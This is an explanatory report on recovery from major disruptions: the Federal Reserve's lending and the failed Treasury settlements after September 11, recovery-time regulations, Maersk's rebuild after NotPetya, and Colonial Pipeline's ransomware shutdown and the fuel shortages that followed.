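When banks respond less to incoming payments, the system needs more money to make the same payments. Each dollar in the banks' accounts moved more than 100 times a day before the attacks, but fewer than 20 times a day by September 14.

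McAndrews and Potter suggest that banks may have held on to money because they no longer trusted the usual payments to arrive, or that broken telephones may have slowed the checks staff make before releasing a payment. The first explanation has some support, because payments were still disorderly on Friday, when engineers had largely solved the communication problems. But some of the 20 banks may have been physically unable to send payments, which would lower the average response even if no bank had become more cautious. The estimates show that coordination broke down, but they don't show how much of the breakdown was due to fear.

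### What the Federal Reserve lent

Around noon on September 11 the Federal Reserve announced that it was open and that banks could borrow from it. English reports that some people in the government wanted the president to close every bank in the country so that everyone could concentrate on recovery. Roger Ferguson, the only member of the Fed's board in Washington that day, argued that this would make people afraid that they couldn't get their money, and the banks stayed open.

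To supply money, the Fed lent directly to banks through its discount window. It also lent to securities dealers through overnight repurchase agreements, or repos, in which it bought government debt that the dealers promised to buy back the next day. It let banks overdraw their accounts overnight without the usual penalty, and it exchanged dollars for foreign currency with other central banks, which could lend the dollars to their own banks.

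The Fed also lent money through its handling of paper cheques. It normally flew cheques around the country to collect on them, but the government had grounded all aircraft. The Fed kept crediting banks for deposited cheques on the usual schedule, even though it could not yet collect from the banks that owed the money. The amount credited but not yet collected is called float, and it had averaged less than $1 billion a day that year.

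Lacker, an economist at the Richmond Fed, set out the amounts outstanding at the end of each day, in billions of dollars:

| Date | Discount loans | Overnight overdrafts | Overnight repos | Cheque float | Drawn by foreign central banks | Banks' balances at the Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Sept 11 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| Sept 12 | 46 | 4 | 38 | 23 | 5 | 109 |
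| Sept 13 | 8 | 0 | 70 | 47 | 20 | 121 |
| Sept 14 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 44 | 9 | 111 |
| Sept 17 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 12 | 0 | 45 |
| Sept 18 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Sept 19 | 3 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Sept 20 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Sept 21 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

The columns do not add up to the balances because other items, such as the cash that banks withdrew, also affect the balances. GAO's report gives a much larger figure of about $323 billion for September 11 to 14. That total seems to add each night's loans together, so it counts money more than once if the Fed lent it overnight and then lent it again the next day.

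The Fed relied on discount loans, made directly to banks, for the first two days and on repos with dealers after that. A bank that was short of funds could ask the Fed for a discount loan, but money lent to dealers had to reach that bank through the market in which banks lend to one another, which was working badly early in the week.

The Fed also had a manual fallback. Fedwire never stopped, because its processing centre was outside lower Manhattan, but more than 30 banks lost their connection to it. Most reconnected over dial-up telephone lines. Others phoned in their payments, sometimes on bankers' personal mobile phones, and Fed staff typed them in. Banks normally phoned in $200 million to $400 million of payments a day, but in the three days from September 11 they phoned in about $151 billion.

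McAndrews and Potter acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the lending helped. They calculate that discount loans made the banks' balances only 8 or 9 percent less concentrated on the first two days than they would otherwise have been. A better sign that the lending helped is that the interest rate at which banks lend to one another stayed close to the Fed's target of 3.5 percent on September 11 and 12. Lacker argues that without the Fed's money, banks would have bid that rate up and might have sold assets to raise cash, pushing down their prices. Both studies come from inside the Federal Reserve, but the steady interest rate is a matter of record.

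Lacker also points out that much of this lending was almost automatic. Most banks could already overdraw their accounts during the day, and an overdraft that remained at closing time became some form of overnight loan. To avoid lending, the Fed would have had to block payments during the crisis.

### The trades that failed

Payments were close to normal by September 21. Trades in government debt took longer to sort out, because records of them had burned. Trading in this market starts early, so before the attacks dealers had already agreed about $500 billion of repos and $80 billion of other trades. Many of these trades had gone through specialist brokers, and the attacks severely disrupted eight of the nine brokers. Cantor Fitzgerald, the largest, lost 658 employees. Another broker in the World Trade Center had relied on backup facilities in the other tower.

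Clerks reconstructed the lost trades from the records of the dealers on each side, which took weeks and in some cases months. Because both dealers had recorded each trade, their books served as an unplanned, independent backup. An industry association recommended that firms take five days to settle trades instead of one, which gave them time to catch up but doubled the load when one-day settlement returned.

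A trade "fails" when the seller does not deliver the securities on the agreed day. GAO puts failed trades in government debt at about $500 million a day before the attacks, more than $450 billion on September 12, and an average of about $100 billion a day through September 28. Lacker, citing economists at the New York Fed, gives weekly averages, which rose from $1.7 billion a day to $190 billion a day in the week ending September 19.

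By then most of the computers and telephones were working. Fleming and Garbade (2002), whom Lacker cites, explain that delivery failures stayed high because sellers had little reason to avoid them. A seller who delivers late also gets paid late and loses interest on the money, about $830 a day on a $10 million trade at 3 percent. A seller could avoid the loss by borrowing the missing securities, but investors were reluctant to lend them, and borrowing cost about as much as continuing to fail. Interest rates were also falling, partly because the Fed had cut its target to support the economy, which made failing even cheaper.

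Settlement failures were worst for the newest ten-year Treasury notes. The Treasury solved the problem on October 4 by holding an unscheduled auction of more of these notes. In *Explaining Settlement Fails*, Fleming and Garbade later found, in data from 1990 to 2004, that failures often surged because traders had too little incentive to deliver, and only sometimes because of a technical disruption. After the repairs were done, this part of the market still needed a larger supply of notes to recover fully.

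### The software fault of 1985

The Bank of New York had needed rescuing once before. On Thursday, November 21, 1985, faulty software stopped it from sending government securities to their buyers. When a security moves through the Fed's system, the payment moves in the opposite direction at the same moment. The bank therefore kept paying for securities as they arrived, but collected nothing because it could not send any on.

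The Fed kept its securities system open until 1:30 in the morning so the bank could try to fix the fault, but the attempts failed. The bank borrowed $700 million from private lenders after midnight and was still overdrawn by $23.6 billion. The New York Fed covered $22.6 billion of this with a discount loan. The other $1 billion became an overnight overdraft because the first estimate of the shortfall had been too low. The bank's total assets at the end of September had been only $15.9 billion, but the Fed could lend more than that because the bank also pledged securities it held for customers and had the right to use. The New York Fed valued all the collateral at $36 billion.

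Lacker compares the two episodes. In 1985 the fault drained money from the Bank of New York, so the Fed lent to that bank. In 2001 money piled up there, so the Fed lent mainly to others. There were no signs of a bank run either time. Lacker also repeats a story, which he calls folklore, that other firms did not believe the bank's software explanation in 1985 until senior Fed officials confirmed it.

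### What central bank money can and cannot do

In both cases, a bank that could not pay by closing time would have defaulted that evening without a loan from the central bank. The loan gave technicians another day to work but did not fix software or telephone lines. McAndrews and Potter say that the Fed's lending did not resolve the banks' physical problems and that its purpose was to change how banks behaved in the meantime.

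This works only if the central bank's own systems are running, the central bank knows that the borrowers are solvent, and the delayed payments eventually arrive. All of this was true in 2001, when American banks were in good health. Lacker warns that a similar disruption during a banking crisis would be much harder to handle, because officials would have to distinguish banks that were waiting for money from banks that had lost it. A cyberattack that destroyed the records of who owed what could create the same difficulty even among healthy banks.

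Payment systems can also be designed to need less money. CHIPS, a private system for large payments, searches for payments that offset one another and settles them together. Mayer reports that it handled about $1.2 trillion a day with deposits of about $2.3 billion. It kept running through the crisis, though Mayer concedes that the Fed's support helped it indirectly. If the three banks in the earlier example had settled everything together, B would have needed only $25. But B would still have had to send its payment instructions, which its broken computers could not do. McAndrews and Potter were interested in such systems but left open how well they would work if one bank could not send payments.

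Lacker notes that banks have less reason to pay for their own backups if they expect the central bank to rescue them with loans, and this is an argument for regulators to set recovery times.

### The two-hour target

GAO's review suggested that firms would not do enough on their own to prepare for outages. In the first half of 2002, GAO examined 15 exchanges, clearing organisations, trading networks and payment processors. Four had no backup site, and six had one only 2 to 10 miles from their main site.

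In April 2003 the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published the *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System*. The regulators asked the organisations at the core of clearing and settlement to be able to resume work on the day of a disruption, with a goal of two hours. Firms with a significant role in critical markets had a goal of four hours. Backup sites were not to depend on the same staff, power, transport or telephone networks as the main site. While drafting the paper, the regulators had raised the possibility of a minimum distance of 200 to 300 miles between the sites, but the final version set none.

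GAO criticized the regulators for setting goals for clearing but not for trading. One reason to put clearing first is that investors can wait a few days to trade, as they did in 2001, but firms that have already traded are counting on the money. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges to have backup systems designed to resume trading by the next business day.

The two-hour target became international in 2012 with the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, written by a committee of central banks and the international association of securities regulators. Under the principles, payment systems, clearing houses and similar organisations should aim in their recovery plans to have critical computer systems running again within two hours and to complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances.

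These rules suit disasters like the one in 2001, when an organisation might lose a building but still have good records elsewhere. The main objection to the two-hour target is that a cyberattack may corrupt the records themselves, and a mirrored backup site would then hold the same errors. If the system restarted anyway, it could send wrong payments, which are final on a system like Fedwire. The banks that received the money might already have paid it to others, so the errors would spread as the shortages did in 2001.

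Finding the errors could easily take more than two hours. If an operator discovers at 3 p.m. that its records have been wrong since 9 a.m., it has to find the last correct record and then check six hours of payments. On an ordinary day in 2001, Fedwire carried more than 400,000 transfers. Investigators may also need some time to be sure that the attacker has gone.

The international regulators replied in their *Guidance on Cyber Resilience for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2016). They kept the target, arguing that other firms still need the payments however hard the target is to meet, but described it as a capability that operators should design and test for. During a real attack, operators should judge when they can restart without making the damage worse, bearing in mind the importance of finishing settlement that day. The regulators also told operators to plan for missing the target,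 and suggested agreements under which participants would supply clean data, much as the dealers did informally in 2001. Some banks now also keep protected copies of their customers' account records.

This answers the worry about safety, because no operator has to restart on records it does not trust. It also makes the two-hour figure a poor forecast of how long an outage would last after an attack on data. If an operator waited for clean records, the central bank would have to keep other banks supplied with money, possibly without knowing which of them could repay.

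## Rebuilding Maersk's computers after NotPetya

In June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk lost most of its Windows computers around the world to malicious software in about an hour. Its ships, cranes and offices were undamaged. New York's financial firms had nearly the opposite problem in 2001, when they lost offices and telephone lines but kept most of their records.

The software, now called NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand but was a wiper, built to destroy data. SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack* reports that the US and Ukrainian governments attributed it to Russia. The malware arrived on June 27 through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, so it could reach any foreign company that filed taxes in Ukraine. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021),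 puts Maersk's share of world shipping capacity at nearly one-fifth and cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage to all victims.

### What Maersk lost and what survived

Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time of the attack, later said in a talk that NotPetya had destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, 2019). Staff could not print or open shared files, and the office telephones did not work because they ran over the same network. Banks's team checked 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen headquarters and found eight that worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

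Banks ordered the whole network shut down. Banks says this took six to eight hours, while Steinberg and colleagues say about two. Either was too slow to save most machines, because the malware had spread within seven minutes. Switching the machines back on would not have ended the outage, although Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) describes the shutdown of its container businesses as a precaution.

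Six of Maersk's nine businesses, including its oil and drilling companies, operated normally, and crews stayed in control of every ship. Mainframes, central data storage and servers running Linux rather than Windows were also unaffected. Maersk could therefore recover its business data from backups, and its chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that the company had lost none. His statement probably doesn't cover files saved only on employees' laptops.

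### Why the identity directory came first

Suppose a clerk in Rotterdam wants to look up a booking. The clerk's laptop sends a name and password to a server that holds a copy of the identity directory. That server confirms who the clerk is and lists the clerk's groups, and the booking server lets the clerk in if one of those groups has access. The booking program also has its own account in the directory, which the database checks before releasing any records.

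If every copy of the directory disappears, engineers can still fully restore the booking database from a backup, but nobody can log in to use it. Creating the accounts again under the same names does not restore their access, because Windows attaches permissions to a hidden number assigned to each account, and a new account gets a new number. Technicians would have to recreate every user, group and computer, then grant their permissions again on every server.

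Maersk kept its directory, which ran on Microsoft's Active Directory software, on about 150 synchronised servers, so if one failed, staff could rebuild it from the others. Steinberg and colleagues explain that nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. All the copies were on one network, and none was an independent backup. The index showing what was in the company's other backups was also on an infected server.

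### The copy that survived in Africa

Staff in Britain phoned hundreds of colleagues around the world to ask whether any directory server had survived. One had, because a power cut had taken it off the network before the malware struck.

Accounts differ on where it was. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana. In their version, the office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. Their case study draws heavily on a 2018 *Wired* article by Andy Greenberg and names no witness to this episode.

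Two senior Maersk managers have said the server was in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks, who led the recovery, recalled that after a 48-hour power cut there, the local administrator removed the hard drive and the company's jet collected both the administrator and the drive. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports a conference talk in which Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, also named Lagos but said the server travelled in a first-class airline seat.

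The evidence for Nigeria is stronger, mainly because Banks was in charge. Powell may have been repeating what colleagues said, and the details of the flight show how stories change when people retell them on stage. Since the drive also passes through Nigeria in the Ghana version, both versions may describe the same journey. In every account, the copy was the only one left and a power cut saved it.

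### The order of the rebuild

Maersk contained the attack on June 28. In the first three days, its staff and specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte took the malware apart to learn how it worked, designed a better-protected installation of Windows, and fetched the surviving drive. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), Maersk did not fully understand the attack until the third day.

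Banks had asked Microsoft whether the locked computers could be decrypted. Microsoft managed it, but only one machine at a time, so Banks decided to wipe everything and start again. He thinks this saved eight to ten days.

Maersk restored the directory next, which took until the ninth day. Powell called that "not good enough" and said the target should be 24 hours. Maersk spent some of the nine days finding the drive and flying it to Britain, which a tested offline copy nearby would have made unnecessary.

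Maersk restored its servers and applications next. A Deloitte team in Britain, the Netherlands and India checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in 10 days, each before it went into use. According to a timeline from Banks in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019), all the global applications were working again after two weeks.

According to the same timeline, 2,000 laptops were ready by the ninth day, many of them bought in ordinary shops, and all of the roughly 49,000 were rebuilt after four weeks. Maersk therefore rebuilt about 47,000 in the last 19 days, or nearly 2,500 a day. To reach that rate, it trained sales and support staff to set up computers, which freed its technicians for harder work.

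Maersk ran short of memory sticks for installing Windows. In a talk covered by Fraud Conference News' *Implementing the Lessons Learned From Maersk's Major Cyberattack* (2020), Lewis Woodcock, a Maersk security manager, said the team had bought every stick within 25 miles of its British office. Maersk then sent the installation files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those firms' local offices, where staff copied them onto sticks.

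The number of outside helpers is uncertain. Banks said in 2025 that Deloitte and IBM had added 10,000 people to Maersk's 2,000 technology staff. Deloitte counts just over 130 of its own professionals, working in shifts, and Steinberg and colleagues describe up to 600 Maersk and Deloitte employees at the British centre at any one time. Banks may have been counting everyone who helped worldwide, but the gap is too wide to treat 10,000 as firm.

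The most useful outsiders may have been a few specialists. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019), Banks said Maersk could not hire enough of them from technology firms or consultancies because so many companies needed the same skills. It borrowed engineers from customers, suppliers and partners that the malware had not hit. Banks credits this to Maersk's openness about the attack, which meant those firms knew from the news that it needed help.

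### Ten days, five weeks or three months

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months (quoted in Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*).

The people who did the work give a slower timetable. Dates from several of them fit together once each is matched to what was finished:

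| Time after the attack | What Maersk had working | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Bookings from customers with existing accounts | Maersk |
| 9 days | The identity directory | Powell, in The Daily Swig |
| 10 days | Core infrastructure | Woodcock, in Fraud Conference News |
| 2 weeks | All global applications | Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| 4 weeks | All laptops | Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |
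| 5 weeks | Core IT, including a worldwide upgrade to Windows 10 | Deloitte |
| Nearly 2 months | "Full recovery" | Steinberg and colleagues |
| 3 months | The whole business online | Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine |

Snabe's figure of ten days probably refers to the core infrastructure, which fits Powell's figure of nine days to recover the directory. It can't include 45,000 PCs, because Banks had only 2,000 laptops ready by then. Woodcock says explicitly that the infrastructure came first and the 50,000 laptops afterwards.

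Deloitte's five weeks cover more work, including more than 60,000 laptop builds. That is more than the malware destroyed, so some builds were probably upgrades to healthy machines. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* says the "entire technology estate" was rebuilt in the same five weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Banks's three months unless the remaining time went on smaller local systems and unfinished work.

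Maersk restored individual services between two days and two weeks after the attack, and took two to three months to recover fully. Adam Banks recalled not going home for 70 days.

### Moving containers by hand

The malware disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals. Their cranes and gates depended on computers that tracked each container's location and contents. Without the computers, staff had to check containers by hand, and they worried most about medicines that could spoil. Refrigerated containers needed temporary power, and truck drivers queued outside for hours.

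Skou said that the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but some were out for longer. *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal, the port's largest, was closed from June 27 to July 1. Deloitte says that restarting the most automated terminal took nine days. Terminals that had replaced the most workers with machines were presumably the least able to operate manually.

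Elsewhere employees improvised with paper, WhatsApp, personal Gmail accounts and Post-it notes. One customer service team built its own booking program, which took more than 30,000 bookings while the normal system was down. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance, as long as it filed the documents later. This kept containers moving but created a backlog of paperwork.

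At Davos, Snabe said volume had fallen by only about 20 percent while staff worked by hand. Banks said 95 percent of containers arrived on time. These figures are compatible, since a container already at sea could arrive on schedule while Maersk was losing new bookings.

Maersk's accounts offer a rough check. The British transport institute CILT(UK) reprinted a statement in which Skou blamed the recovery from the attack for a 2.5 percent fall in the container line's third-quarter volume. A 20 percent fall lasting about eleven days would reduce volume by that much over a 92-day quarter. But volume had grown 1.7 percent year on year in the previous quarter. If that growth would otherwise have continued, the attack cost Maersk about 4 percent of the quarter's volume, equivalent to a 20 percent fall lasting 19 days. If volume would instead have grown by 5 percent, in line with world container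 traffic, the loss was equivalent to a 20 percent fall lasting about a month.

So either volume fell by more than 20 percent for a time, or manual work kept it down for longer than the ten days in Snabe's account. Skou said in August that the effect lasted a couple of weeks in July, but Maersk later reported in its third-quarter statement that the attack had mainly affected July and August.

Maersk's manual fallback also depended on conditions that other companies may not meet. Its ships could sail without head office. Customers and customs officers knew the company and were willing to wait for the documents, much as Irish publicans had accepted cheques from their regulars.

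### What it cost Maersk

In August 2017 Maersk expected the attack to reduce its results by $200 million to $300 million, mostly through lost revenue in July. It later narrowed the range to $250 million to $300 million. Banks put the cost at $350 million in 2019, including $30 million for recovery, and at $700 million in 2025, excluding lost revenue. These two estimates conflict, since the second is more than 20 times the recovery cost in the first. Steinberg and colleagues write that some Maersk staff reportedly thought the official estimate was too low.

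Maersk's own range is the safest estimate of the direct effect on its results. It excludes losses to others, such as truckers who waited at the gates without compensation. The head of an American trucking association put the truckers' losses in the tens of millions of dollars.

Maersk could absorb the loss, which was about 1 percent of the $30.9 billion in revenue it reported for the year in its *2017 Annual Report*. In June it had $11.3 billion in cash and available credit.

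### Why TNT took longer

TNT Express, a European parcel company that FedEx had bought the year before, was infected with the same malware on the same day. On July 17, nearly three weeks later, FedEx (2017) told investors that all of TNT's depots were open and most services were available. But employees were still doing a significant part of the work by hand, and deliveries and invoices were widely delayed. FedEx could not estimate when TNT would fully restore its systems, and thought it "reasonably possible" that TNT would never restore all of them or recover all its critical business data. FedEx had no insurance covering the attack.

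On September 19, twelve weeks after the attack, FedEx reported that TNT had restored substantially all of its critical operational systems. TNT's volume, revenue and profit were still below their earlier levels, and the attack had cost about $300 million in that quarter alone. FedEx mentioned a "lingering impact" on revenue as late as the quarter that ended in February 2018. Estimates of the total cost to FedEx are about $400 million.

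Some of the contrast between TNT and Maersk comes from the measure used. Banks's figure of three months for Maersk's whole business is about as long as TNT's twelve weeks. But Maersk had its global applications back in two weeks, and TNT was still relying heavily on manual work after three weeks, so TNT seems to have been slower at the stage that mattered most to customers.

The best-supported explanation is the state of the data. Maersk's central storage survived, while FedEx warned that TNT might not recover critical data the malware had encrypted. Companies word such warnings for the worst case, so this does not prove that TNT lost data permanently, but searching for usable data would still have taken time.

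Other causes are plausible but harder to test. FedEx was still merging TNT into its own business, which could have complicated the repair, though it also let FedEx send some TNT parcels through its own undamaged network. Customers could also switch to another carrier by the next day, which may be why TNT's sales recovered more slowly than its computers.

The American drug maker Merck lost more money than either company, $870 million according to Steinberg and colleagues, and the attack disrupted its vaccine production. The larger loss doesn't show that Merck's computers took longer to repair, because it can include lost sales. But working on paper is harder for a vaccine plant than for a shipping clerk recording container numbers, because the plant can't sell a batch without reliable records of how it was made. The snack maker Mondelez lost nearly $190 million.

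Maersk's recovery may also look unusually good because the company spoke publicly about it. Powell said several other big victims had been less open, so slower and messier recoveries may have gone unreported.

### How much of it was luck

Banks estimates that the drive from Lagos saved as much as four weeks. Nearly everything else was waiting for the directory, so most of those weeks would have been added to the whole recovery. Global applications might have returned after six weeks instead of two.

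Maersk was also unlucky. The server running the tax program was due to move to the cloud the following weekend. The day before the attack, an administrator with control over the whole network had logged on to it, which gave the malware the same control. Banks's guess was that with tighter limits on such accounts, the malware would have reached 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000.

Maersk is a weaker example of good preparation because its recovery depended on a lucky power cut in Lagos. For the same reason, nine days is not a reliable estimate of the normal time to restore a directory. The company had no plan for losing all its technology at once, and it had budgeted for a safer network design but never built it. Steinberg and colleagues report that the redesign did not count towards the IT executives' pay.

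Maersk's reliance on the drive weakens the case much less as evidence that a company can recover from losing nearly all its computers. Without the drive, Maersk would have had to recreate its directory from staff lists, surviving servers and people's memories. This would have been slow, and Banks's estimate of four weeks may be too short for a company with offices in 130 countries. But Maersk still had its business data and its employees. It could have paid for the extra delay even if it had lasted twice as long and the losses had been several times as large. The greater danger would have been customers moving to other shipping lines, but those lines would still have carried the cargo.

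Outside help mattered at least as much as the drive, and it had little to do with luck. Shops had laptops to sell, Microsoft and IBM had working networks, and customs officers could accept late paperwork because their own systems were running. Even though NotPetya hit only about 7,000 companies, Banks could not hire enough people with certain skills. If an attack also disabled suppliers, consultancies and rival shipping lines, a company in Maersk's position would have to wait for them to recover first.

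## Why Colonial Pipeline shut down and how it restarted

In May 2021 the American fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that was probably in working order. Unlike Maersk's staff, who could see that their computers were broken, Colonial's staff could not tell whether criminals had reached the computers that controlled the pipeline. The pipeline stayed off for about five and a half days. Part of that time was spent on checks, which can delay a restart even when nothing is wrong.

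Colonial's system runs about 5,500 miles, from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor. It carries about 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day, roughly 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company does not own the fuel or the stations that sell it.

### The morning of May 7

A criminal group called DarkSide locked Colonial's files with ransomware and demanded payment for the key. According to the chief executive's written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), an employee found the ransom note on the office network just before 5 a.m. and told the control room supervisor, who ordered a halt. Anyone at Colonial may stop work that seems unsafe. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and by 6:10 had confirmed that the whole system had stopped, including its roughly 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

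DarkSide had entered through an old remote-access account that Colonial did not mean to keep in use and that required only a password. In the hearing transcript *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), Blount said the whole pipeline had never stopped before, except for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date.

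The ransomware locked business computers. Separate computers monitor and control the pumps and valves, and Colonial disconnected some of those computers to protect them. According to GAO's *Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack Highlights Need for Better Federal and Private-Sector Preparedness* (2021), disconnecting them halted the pipeline, and there was no sign by May 12 that the attackers had breached the control systems.

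### From isolation to restart

Colonial called the FBI within hours and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and help rebuild. With Mandiant's help, Colonial had some local lines running by hand the same day. Blount told the Senate committee that managers had considered running the whole system that way but decided that repairing the business computers would be quicker. A few employees still remembered how to run the pipeline by hand, but many others had retired.

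At first, nobody knew whether the attackers had also damaged the pipe. Employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting it, over five times its length, and Colonial doubled its inspection flights. They found no damage. Colonial kept the pipe under pressure, with workers reading gauges in the field, so it could restart faster. Operators of an electricity grid must restart without this advantage after a total blackout.

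Meanwhile, technicians scanned the company's computers for malware and restored the ones the pipeline needed. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of Wednesday, May 12. According to the Department of Energy, the company announced on May 13 that the entire system had restarted and deliveries to all markets had begun.

### The ransom and the backups

Blount decided on the evening of May 7 to negotiate, and the next day Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. *Colonial Pipeline paid hackers nearly $5 million ransom in cryptocurrency* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2021) dated the payment to May 7, but Blount said under oath that it was made on May 8.

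Turton and colleagues also reported, from a person familiar with the recovery, that the attackers' decryption tool was so slow that Colonial kept using its own backups. According to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Colonial Pipeline CEO over ransomware payment* (2021), Charles Carmakal of Mandiant later told Congress that the tool had bugs but worked, and that the backups would have been sufficient without it. SC Media's *I did not like handing that money over to criminals* reports that Mandiant did not use the tool because restoring from backups was quicker. Blount said the company had used the keys and they had helped, though they were "not perfect". Colonial may have used them on less urgent machines. Either way, the payment probably did little to speed the restart.

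Mandiant eventually judged the backups to be very good, but it needed days to go through them, so Blount could not have known that on the first evening. He paid to have another way to get the data back if the backups failed. If Colonial had recently tested a full restoration, it would have had less reason to pay. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. FCW's *Colonial CEO defends $4.3M ransomware payment* (2021) reports that the recovered bitcoins were worth only about $2.3 million by then because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

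### Computers, pipeline and petrol stations

The date of Colonial's recovery depends on what one counts.

| | Stopped | Basic service back | Later condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business computers | Before 5 a.m., May 7 | Critical systems by May 12 | Seven finance systems returned only in the week of June 8 |
| Pipeline | 6:10 a.m., May 7 | Evening of May 12 | Deliveries to all markets on May 13 |
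| Petrol stations | Shortages spreading by May 11 | Gradual, from mid-May | 47 percent of North Carolina's stations empty on May 18 |

Restoring the computer systems took longest. A month after the attack, Blount expected that work to continue, and said other victims had described taking years to finish it. Bloomberg's *Colonial Pipeline's computer network temporarily goes dark* (2021) reports that on May 18 the system refiners and other customers use to reserve space and track their fuel failed for part of the day. Colonial restored it, and fuel kept moving throughout.

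On May 12, the day of the restart, more than 70 percent of the stations in Charlotte and Raleigh had no petrol, according to a situation report distributed by Randolph County (2021). Shortages became more widespread the next day, according to Reuters' *U.S. retail gasoline shortages worsen as pipeline attempts restart* (2021). Thorbecke's *Gas hits highest price in 6 years, fuel outages persist* (2021) reported more than 12,000 stations without fuel on May 17. WTVD's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations continue to fall* (2021) reported that 47 percent of North Carolina stations were without fuel the day after Colonial said its operations were back to normal.

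### Why the shortages outlasted the shutdown

The Southeast has few sources of fuel besides the pipeline. No refinery between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic states makes much transport fuel, according to the government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, so the region relied on stored fuel during the shutdown. Meanwhile, Gulf Coast refiners were running short of space to store petrol they could not ship, according to S&P Global Platts (2021).

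Fuel also travels slowly through the pipeline, at about 5 miles an hour, or 120 miles a day, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an EIA report. The pipe was still full when the pumps started, so some fuel came out at once, but not always the kind a town needed. Different fuels share the system in batches, with premium petrol followed by regular on one main line (Bussewitz and Tucker, 2021, *Ransom paid, fuel is flowing*). If the next batch of regular was 360 miles away, a storage terminal that had run out would have waited three days for it. Trucks then had to take the fuel to the stations, and the country was short of drivers.

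The pipeline had little spare capacity to make up for missed deliveries. The EIA describes it as a system of 2.5 million barrels (105 million gallons) a day, and it normally carries about 100 million gallons, which leaves about 5 million to spare. At that rate, replacing the 550 million gallons missed over five and a half days would take 110 days through the pipeline alone. The capacity and normal flow are both rounded, so the true time could be very different. But the region did not have to replace every gallon, because some fuel came by other routes and storage tanks could stay lower than usual for a while.

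The government made it easier to move fuel by other routes. It let truckers drive longer hours and carry heavier loads. The Department of Energy also lists waivers of fuel standards and of the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels.

Panic buying caused much of the shortage at filling stations. Suppose a town has 10,000 cars with 14-gallon tanks that are half full on average, and its drivers burn 15,000 gallons a day. If everyone fills up at once, they take an extra 70,000 gallons from the stations, nearly five days' normal sales, even if they drive no more than usual. Stations could therefore run dry while there was still fuel nearby. Alabama's terminals had fuel on May 11, when the head of the state's fuel retailers' association blamed panic buying for the empty stations (Argus Media, *Shut pipeline drains US southeast fuel pumps*, 2021). Two days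 later, the North Carolina Governor's Office (2021) said there was fuel in and around the state but tankers needed time to deliver it.

Estimates of the surge in national petrol demand differ. GasBuddy, a price-tracking service, put the rise over the week at 14.3 percent, according to Randolph County's situation report. OPIS (2021), a fuel data firm, calculated 8.5 percent for a similar week, while official statistics implied 4.8 percent. The official method tracks fuel leaving large storage sites, so it can miss petrol that drivers pump from a station's own tanks. The rise must have been much steeper than these national figures in the states where people were queuing.

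An analyst quoted by Bussewitz and Tucker expected demand to fall once the panic passed, because drivers would already have full tanks. But drivers first had to believe that the fuel was coming back.

### Was the shutdown necessary?

Colonial defends the shutdown by pointing to what its staff knew at 5:55 that morning. They had a ransom note but did not know where the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. Blount told senators that even a 1 percent chance of a compromised control system justified shutting down the pipeline.

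Others suspected a commercial motive. Jalopnik's *The Colonial Pipeline Was Fine, But Its Owner Shut It Down* quotes a CNN report in which three people briefed on the matter said Colonial halted the pipeline because the attack had compromised its billing system and it feared it could not work out what to charge. The journalist Kim Zetter had raised the possibility earlier. One of CNN's sources said the restart took time partly because billing was central to the pipeline's operation.

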